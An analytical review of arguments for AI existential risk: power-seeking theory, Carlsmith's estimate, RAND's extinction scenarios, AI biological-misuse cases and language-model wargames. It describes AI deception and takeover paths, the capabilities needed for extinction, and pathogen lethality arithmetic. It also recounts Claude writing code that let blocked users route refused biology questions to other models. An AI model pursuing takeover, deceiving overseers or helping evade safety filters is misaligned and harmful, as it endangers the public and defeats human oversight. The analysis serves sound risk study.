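*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the argument does not need to assume random desires. If a system has to persist to achieve its goal, a human power to override it is a disadvantage, whatever the goal is. But the paper concedes that the size of this disadvantage is an open question, and a small one might not lead a system to do anything drastic. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, similarly holds that the critics have not removed the safety concern but do "change the empirical burden".

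A bias toward seeking power could still be dangerous. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) raises an objection that seems more damaging. Even if power would be useful to an AI system, it does not follow that the system would pursue it, let alone permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for loss of control therefore also requires that the system care too little about people to hold back, and whether it does depends largely on its training.

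### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that seeking power is the normal case. The best-known attempt is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their imaginary agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function specifies how much each state is worth, and the agent always acts so as to collect as much as possible over time. They define the power of a state s as

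Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E means the average over many reward functions. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction containing γ keeps the total from growing without limit. Power is therefore how well the agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

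Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and remain in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10. In this sense, an agent with more options has more power.

The theorems are based on counting the goals that favour each option. For example, an agent might be able to shut down or settle in any of nine other states. Across all the ways of assigning ten different rewards to these ten states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth. In the rest, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with suitable symmetries, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger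 set of options as favour the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

These results assume that the agent behaves optimally and can observe its whole situation, which few real systems do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends them to many other ways of making decisions. Neither version proves that AI would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, and say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

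Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems count possible goals without accounting for how an agent came to have its goals. He would, for example, much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more rearrangements that make him a criminal. The number of such rearrangements doesn't show that he was ever likely to become one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but warn that this may be hard.

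He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same as being off. In the second case, the number of available states is weak evidence of what an agent would do.

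Tarsney also points out that instrumental convergence does not predict which option an unknown agent would choose when neither gives more power in general. Suppose, for example, that an agent facing a lottery over ten outcomes can either remove one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome's chance to 25 percent and leave the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome should remove it, whereas an agent that likes only one should make it more likely.

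The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. An agent might still not seek that power if it already expected to do very well, or if the downsides of trying were too great. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts little about an agent with many rivals but more about one that could realistically take over, a kind of agent people have no experience with.

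### Does training produce the intended goals?

Developers train a modern AI system with an automatic process that adjusts it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals in line by line. Nobody can easily inspect what goals the system has acquired, and rewards can be wrong in ways that nobody notices. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that received rewards for having few dry tomatoes in view and learned to put a bucket over its head.

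*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), a study of the chance of an AI catastrophe, connects such failures with Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. People already pursue imperfect stand-ins, such as GDP per person, for what they value, and discover the side effects later. A superintelligence could pursue a stand-in much more thoroughly.

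A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In another experiment, an agent learned to collect keys and open chests. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad points out that these are very simple systems, and that a language model has read a great deal about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected it for sensible moral reasons. He expects some misalignment, but argues that some misaligned systems, such as one that slightly overvalues green tea, wouldn't disempower anyone.

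GPT-4o's answer shows that a model can correctly identify what people want, but not that it will act accordingly. A con artist can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it. As Thorstad acknowledges, a system that aimed to disempower humanity would gain nothing by announcing it, and language models have sometimes disobeyed clear instructions in laboratory tests. Still, the examples of buckets and keys don't provide enough evidence to predict the end of human control. Even Carlsmith thinks it plausible that heavily penalizing visible power-seeking during training would do much to eliminate it.

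### Could people stop it?

Unlike the contamination from a nuclear accident, Carlsmith points out, a capable agent could work against the people trying to contain it.

Many people reply that someone would simply turn a superintelligence off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs this as an argument about "checkpoints", or opportunities to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others say that until machines ran the whole economy, a superintelligence would need people to supply electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep humanity alive.

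Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and break into military networks. Before anyone tried to shut it down, it could copy itself around the world or become so essential to power grids that removing it would cause chaos. This reply depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. A system that exceeds people at almost everything would be better at hacking, but it might still lack factories, and even a brilliant plan can fail. The system's dependence on people is a real protection while it lasts, but it could also give the system a reason to cooperate until it no longer needs them.

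Swoboda and colleagues think intervening before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. But people would have to recognize the danger in time and agree to stop, and when an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it.

Studying superintelligence may be necessary even if AI is dangerous only because people are greedy, careless or foolish. Some argue that society should work on those failings instead. If every harm from technology counts as a human failing, blaming AI's dangers on human failings is correct but gives no guidance. Working out which failings matter may require studying the scenarios that this argument dismisses.

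The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially when mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a system can do harm only with the access that people give it or fail to protect. In their view, a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They add that people can audit AI systems, limit their permissions and install fail-safes without solving the alignment problem.

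This objection works well against stories in which a machine goes straight from the laboratory to ruling the world, but less well against the possibility of a system that behaves properly until it can win. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned agent with long-term goals might cooperate for years after its release because open disobedience would not yet be worth the risk. Its good record in minor jobs would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as a problem that better testing can address. They may be right, but the tests would have to improve at least as fast as the systems.

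### AI that improves AI

People would have less time to respond if AI sped up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and they use the term "intelligence explosion" for the rapid increase in intelligence that might follow.

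Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to develop its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit into two years. If each generation instead takes 20 percent longer than the one before, because the easy improvements come first, ten generations take about 26 years. Physical limits rule out the infinite acceleration in the first case, but development could still speed up enormously before reaching those limits.

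In another paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), Thorstad argues that the second pattern is more realistic. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and progress in one part of research can leave another part as the bottleneck. Faster thinking does not immediately produce more chips or electricity, for example. But AI can supply many more researchers as well as faster ones, which might compensate for the harder problems. Nobody can settle which pattern is more realistic by reasoning alone, because the answer depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

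The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. The increase is striking, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude did 26 percent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the overall pace would rise by only about 35 percent.

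*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October article in Decrypt, reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. In an interview published on November 29 and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant something looser than the October report did, or the lab's progress may have changed since then. Either way, AI now contributes substantially to AI research, but these figures do not show an intelligence explosion.

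The argument that people could lose control of AI does not strictly depend on the AI suddenly improving itself. Carlsmith puts little weight on this scenario, because people could also lose control gradually if they kept deploying systems whose problems they had not solved. Slower progress would give them more opportunities to notice and correct mistakes, though.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith stated the argument as six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that can make plans and predict how power would help them.

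| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
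| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His overall estimate in April 2021 was therefore about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent but did not change the individual figures in the report.

The result is proportional to the probability of each premise. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and act, so the first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. Raising both to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9 percent. With the original figures, doubling the 40 percent for the difficulty of alignment gives 10.3 percent, and cutting it to 10 percent gives 1.3 percent. In practice, the probabilities would probably move together, because anyone who learned that alignment was very hard should also expect more damage. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures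 throughout, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

Some critics think the method biases the estimate downwards. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so an argument with more premises tends to get a lower probability. Six premises at 80 percent each give 26 percent, and ten give 11 percent, even if the extra four only spell out details. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for that.

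To check for this bias, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits that this is weak confirmation, since he was already used to thinking about the longer version. Using fewer premises also risks the opposite bias, because it can hide how many things must go wrong. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are unusually worried about it. The calculation helps show where people disagree, but its result deserves little trust.

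### Extinction as the default

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. In Carlsmith's terms, they regard everything after the decision to build as close to certain. Even a 95 percent probability for each of his last four premises would give an 81 percent probability of catastrophe once the first two were true.

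Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that what a system ends up pursuing may be related only oddly and indirectly to its training. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no calories. Similarly, a system that behaved helpfully in training might, once it had more power, prefer something nobody intended. They think very few such preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people.

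This makes extinction the default outcome only if training leaves a system's goals largely unrelated to human welfare. Developers do not pick goals at random, and a system that cared about people even slightly might spare them if doing so took few resources. The analogy with evolution is also imperfect, because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and change their methods after a mistake.

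Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such corrections work only on systems too weak to take over. They argue that alignment has to succeed on the "first critical try", as Growiec and Prettner put it when citing them, because a superintelligence that had escaped control would not allow a second. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from smaller failures, as they do with other technologies. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a system's behavior while it is too weak to defeat its developers shows how it would behave if it could.

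## Scenario studies: could AI kill everyone?

To cause human extinction, an AI system that had defeated its developers would still need a way to kill people, and so would a person using AI as a weapon. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, examines the possible methods.

Michael Vermeer explains the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this, which would take only one convincing scenario. They worked out how AI might exploit three dangers commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, pathogens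 and climate change.

The team counted only the death of every human being, which excluded the collapse of civilization. It asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. These limits make the question unusually clear, but they leave out permanent dictatorship and disempowerment.

### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. If these were spread evenly over the world's land, there would be one for about every 12,000 square kilometres, far more than the blast from any of them would destroy. For people outside the blast areas, most of the danger would come from radioactive fallout and nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises above the rain that would normally wash it out of the air, and it may block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years.

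The RAND team concludes that some people would probably survive even if AI launched every nuclear warhead. There are too few warheads to contaminate all of the world's farmland. Even if AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

The comparison with the meteor is not very comforting, since that impact wiped out about three-quarters of all species. *Extinction of the human species* notes that some past cataclysms might have killed off humans if they had happened today. But people can fish, store food and move to wherever crops still grow, and only a few groups need to succeed for the species to survive. RAND's conclusion seems reasonable as a claim about what would probably happen, but not as a certainty.

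The report also describes three ways AI might start such a war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports RAND's view that strict safeguards currently prevent this, but that this could change if governments make AI part of the decision chain. None of these routes would increase the number of warheads, however, so in RAND's view even an AI that controlled every arsenal probably couldn't cause extinction.

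Disease is harder to dismiss as a cause of extinction. If a pathogen killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8 billion people, about 800,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand might be enough to revive the species eventually. To leave only 4,000 people alive, the pathogen would have to kill 99.99995 percent, or all but one person in two million.

The survivors might be worse off than these figures suggest. If the 800,000 were spread randomly across the population, a city of a million would have about 100 of them and a town of 10,000 would have one. They would have to find food and each other after nearly everyone who ran things had died.

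However, a disease also has to reach its victims. If N people are alive, a share r of them catch the disease and a share k of those die, the number of survivors is

N × (1 − r × k).

A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed 1 percent of the world's population would leave 80 million people alive, many of them already living together. The RAND team thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost 100 percent lethal, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. But communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, so the attacker would have to infect or kill them in some other way. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and would not rule it out.

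Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could leave no habitable place on Earth. People make more plastic than that every year, so industry could produce enough, although hiding that much production from international monitors would be extremely difficult.

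The report calls this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in a passage that The Sociable quotes. The scenario is the best candidate for refuting the hypothesis, but the report adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute, so people might be able to carry it out without AI.

An attacker could also combine methods. The survivors of a pandemic or a nuclear war would be more vulnerable to the next attack, so no single weapon would have to kill everyone. Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios he studied could happen by accident.

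### What an attacker would need

RAND lists four things that an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The team concludes that an AI system lacking any of these four would fail. It also considers it plausible that someone could build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. The list describes an AI system acting by itself, but it also helps in thinking about a human attacker who uses AI as a tool.

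Very few people want everyone dead, including themselves and their families. The cult Aum Shinrikyo was an exception, but governments at war usually want to win and enjoy the results. A misaligned AI system could acquire the objective of killing everyone as a step towards some unrelated goal.

RAND may be too strict in requiring an intention to cause extinction. Humans have unintentionally driven many species to extinction by taking over their habitats. An AI system that controlled most of the Earth's surface and used it for its own purposes could do the same to humans. The claim that extinction could not happen by accident is convincing for the three methods RAND studied, but it does not obviously apply to habitat loss.

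Human attackers have a physical advantage over a misaligned AI system. A government already has laboratories, factories and missiles, and even a lone terrorist can do physical work. A misaligned system would start with only the equipment that people had connected it to. RAND thinks such a system would need human helpers or robots capable of general physical work to carry out a pathogen attack.

It is less clear whether a human attacker or a misaligned AI would be better at keeping a plan secret. A human attacker running a secret chemical industry would need many accomplices, any of whom might talk, though AI could replace some of them. A misaligned system could use copies of itself for much of the planning. But its developers can read its records and run tests on it, which nobody can do to a human conspirator's mind, so it would have to deceive them first.

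The biggest difference between misuse and loss of control is that a human attacker who killed the last survivors would still be alive, so humanity would not yet be extinct. Extinction would require the attackers to die too, or machines that went on killing after their owners were dead, in which case misuse would have become loss of control.

Greenhouse gases are an exception, because they would keep heating the planet after the people who released them had died. RAND's requirements for that scenario don't include an AI that can survive without human maintainers. People misusing AI could therefore in principle cause extinction without an autonomous system, if they were able to make the gases and wanted to.

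A misaligned AI system would outlive the people it killed, but if it killed most people today, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down because too few people would be left to maintain it. This protects people only until machines can do that maintenance.

### Would an AI system have to hurry?

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025), published a month after RAND's report, argued that the RAND team had overlooked how seldom conquerors kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. On this view, an AI system would only have to make resistance seem hopeless. It could also manipulate people's beliefs, or steal money and use it to hire them.

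Once in control, the system could cause extinction by any method and over any period. A commenter defending the post points out that "there's no hurry", because the system might have billions of years.

Permanent control would remove much of the difficulty that RAND describes. Suppose 1,000 communities go into hiding and start no new ones, and a machine regime finds 5 percent of the remaining communities each year. After a century about six are left, and after two centuries there are probably none. The regime could also make people maintain its power stations until it had built robots to do the work. At the start, it would need only enough of RAND's four capabilities to take over and acquire the rest.

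The Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks. The bombing led to surrender because a large army had already invaded the country, so the ratio of deaths to inhabitants leaves out most of the force involved. Foreign armies ended the occupation after only five years. Nobody outside could rescue a world under AI control, but the AI system would first need some equivalent of the invading army. The Observatory suggests manipulation and hired help, but doesn't show that these would be enough.

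One commenter on the post accuses it of moving the goalposts, arguing that RAND asked whether particular methods could kill everyone and that losing control of AI does not make a nuclear warhead more powerful. The commenter also asks for an example of a method that would work. The comment describes RAND's question fairly, but a study of whether an attacker can kill everyone quickly does not settle whether a ruler could do so slowly.

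Supporters of this reply no longer have to explain how an AI system would reach every remote village during a pandemic, but they do have to explain how it would first take over the world and keep control. The reply gives anyone who doubts the arguments for such a takeover no new reason to expect one. A system in complete control might also leave people alive because they no longer posed any threat, in which case humanity would be permanently disempowered but not extinct.

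The disagreement affects what people should do. Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down because he thinks people value its likely benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on heat-trapping chemicals and better pandemic surveillance. Most of these would help against a terrorist, or against an AI system that could still be defeated. They would be of little use once a hostile system had taken over, because it would control the surveillance.

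The Observatory also finds the full report more worrying than Vermeer's article about it. The report treats both the deception of leaders and unauthorized control of nuclear weapons as serious risks. They don't count as extinction risks, mainly because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

### AI and biological weapons

Recent evidence is more plentiful for AI and disease than for the other methods RAND examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that general-purpose AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to making biological weapons. How much this increases the risk is very uncertain, partly because an attacker also has to obtain materials and turn the information into a working weapon.

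In 2025 several major developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This does not show that the models would help, but the developers' own tests no longer gave them enough reassurance to release the models without extra protection.

The most direct way to test whether AI helps novices make a biological weapon is an uplift study. Researchers give two groups of novices the same task, such as a laboratory procedure. One group can use AI, and the other has only ordinary resources such as the internet. Because it would be irresponsible to ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, researchers must use a harmless substitute and then judge how closely it resembles the real task.

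These trials are also hard to interpret because few participants succeed. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed without AI and 10 percent succeed with it. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily find no clear effect even though AI had doubled the success rate. By the time a long trial ends, people may be using better models than the ones it tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the difficulty of such studies as one reason for its uncertainty. A trial with novices also would not measure how much AI helps trained scientists.

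Specialized biological tools raise a separate problem. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 percent of the best-performing tools have a high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore has a high potential for misuse and is available to anyone. Only 3 percent of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards. These ratings describe what someone could do with a tool, not whether anyone has used it to make a weapon. Some of the same abilities are useful for developing medicines.

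When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections as a precaution to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says the company's 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

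Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used or tried to use Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In May 2026, its safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to study changes that could make chikungunya, a painful disease carried by mosquitoes, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help develop vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute.

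The original block worked, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the people who ran the service behind the request regained access within days. They then arranged for other companies' models to answer biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because they described the problem as excessive refusals. It later helped edit some of the project's research documents.

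In one of the other cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept this work on weaker ones, which the company thinks provided mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters did not block it because the application was explicitly about weakening a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which are unlikely to kill everyone because they do not spread from person to person.

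Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Dustin Volz quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI.

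Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's evidence. But a scientist's sincere belief that a project is harmless does not prove that it is. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

These cases fall some way short of extinction. Bird flu has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. If a strain that deadly infected everyone on Earth, about 4 billion people would survive. Anthropic's evidence makes it more plausible that AI could contribute to a catastrophic pandemic, but it does not show how anyone would overcome the main obstacle RAND identified, which is that some communities would isolate themselves. In terms of the recovery formula, AI may raise the chance of a catastrophe but have little effect on the chance of surviving it.

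In RAND's account of a pathogen attack, according to ABC News, people rather than an autonomous AI system would oversee the attack and carry it out. For now, biological weapons seem to be mainly a misuse risk.

### The limits of scenarios

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a complete argument for extinction has to explain separately how a process involving AI would do serious harm, why the harm would spread, why attempts to stop it would fail, and why nobody would survive. Evidence for one step does not automatically support the next.

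Anthropic's cases are evidence about how such a process might begin, while RAND mostly studied how it might end. The Observatory assumes that AI has already taken control. None of them provides the whole argument, and anyone who combines their most alarming parts still has to show that those parts fit together.

A complete argument also has to consider whether safeguards could fail together, because the number of safeguards is a poor measure of safety without knowing what they have in common. If four safeguards each have a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. If all four depend on a communications network that has a 1 percent chance of failing, that chance is at least 1 in 100.

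Neither RAND nor Sienicki and Sienicki estimate the probability of extinction. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, but adding detail does not show how likely it is. *Extinction of the human species* argues more generally that human extinction would require events that are either historically very improbable or completely unprecedented, so history provides little data for estimating its probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

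There may also be methods that nobody has thought of. In 1900, a list of ways to destroy a city would hardly have included the atomic bomb, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission. The Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. This is a serious problem for a study that tries to show AI could not cause extinction, because failing to find a convincing scenario among three kinds of threat is only weak evidence that none exists.

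The total risk could depend heavily on the number of methods. If three methods each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, independently of one another, the total would be about 0.3 percent. With 100 such methods, it would be nearly 10 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because most methods would require similar abilities and a similar motive. A safeguard that prevented AI systems from acquiring the motive would work against unknown methods as well as known ones.

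But an appeal to unknown methods can be impossible to refute. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi". ABC News reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, has admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". That difficulty is not evidence for or against the danger. People may be unable to predict a superintelligence's methods, just as a weaker chess player cannot predict a stronger one's moves, but a new weapon would still have to obey the laws of physics and reach people who live almost everywhere.

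Researchers can still test parts of a scenario. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they stop it after detecting it. Scenarios can also expose gaps in preparation even when nobody knows how likely the scenarios are. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), from a later RAND project, used exercises based on an imagined crisis called "Viral Uplift" to look for ways to improve the US government's readiness for advanced AI. Its proposals include better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful even if the next pandemic had nothing to do with AI.

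## Experiments: models in simulated nuclear crises and in tests of obedience

Researchers have tested parts of these scenarios by putting language models into invented situations and recording what they do. In simulated nuclear crises, models lead or advise countries, which gives some idea of how AI might affect a war. In tests of obedience, models get a chance to defy the people in charge of them, which is relevant to loss of control. Both kinds of experiment have produced alarming results, but the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the situation.

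### Early war games

In a war game, people play the leaders of countries in an imagined conflict. Governments rely on such games partly because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war to learn from. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, replaced all the people with language models. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country and dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and the researchers did not tell them that it was a simulation.

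All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes very suddenly, and to build up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. Training models to follow instructions and avoid harm made a large difference to how often they launched nuclear attacks. Of the four models with this training, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 that had not yet had the training did so in about 7 percent of its actions, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

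That study had no human players to compare the models with. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one wargame to both 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models. The game simulated a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait, with 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more advanced models resembled the experts less.

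All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also readier to let an AI weapon pick out targets. The models could not imitate disagreement. When they wrote out a team's discussion, the imaginary players agreed with one another in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they decided. Such a model would be little help to a leader who wanted to hear the case against a plan.

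### Payne's tournament

The most widely reported experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

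On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and then predicted its opponent's next move. Finally it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, which the models saw as descriptions without numbers:

| Type of action | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Giving ground | 8 | symbolic concession, ceasefire proposal, complete surrender |
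| Return to the starting position | 1 | all forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | sanctions, air strikes, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | moving weapons forward, a test explosion |
| Limited nuclear strikes | 3 | an attack on a military target |
| Threats of all-out nuclear attack | 2 | targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
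| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | an attack on the capital and population centres |

News reports apply the study's most famous figure, 95 percent, to different things. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, while the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats. Payne's paper contains both results. Both sides made nuclear signals of some kind in 95 percent of games, or 20 out of 21, and at least one side reached or exceeded the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95 percent. The exception to the second count was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

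The second count may slightly exaggerate nuclear use, because two of the options above a limited strike are only threats. Payne says that on three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so strikes may have happened in somewhat fewer than 20 games. At least one side still used battlefield nuclear weapons in most games.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models threatened it in 76 percent of games but launched all-out attacks only three times, once deliberately. To imitate accidents and unauthorized launches, the game sometimes raised a nuclear action by one to three steps on the escalation ladder. This turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, a final warning and battlefield strikes, into all-out attacks. Gemini launched the deliberate attack on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been warned that the enemy was about to strike first.

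The three models played differently. When there was no deadline, Claude won all six of its games against other models. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini was erratic, and its actions matched its signals only half the time.

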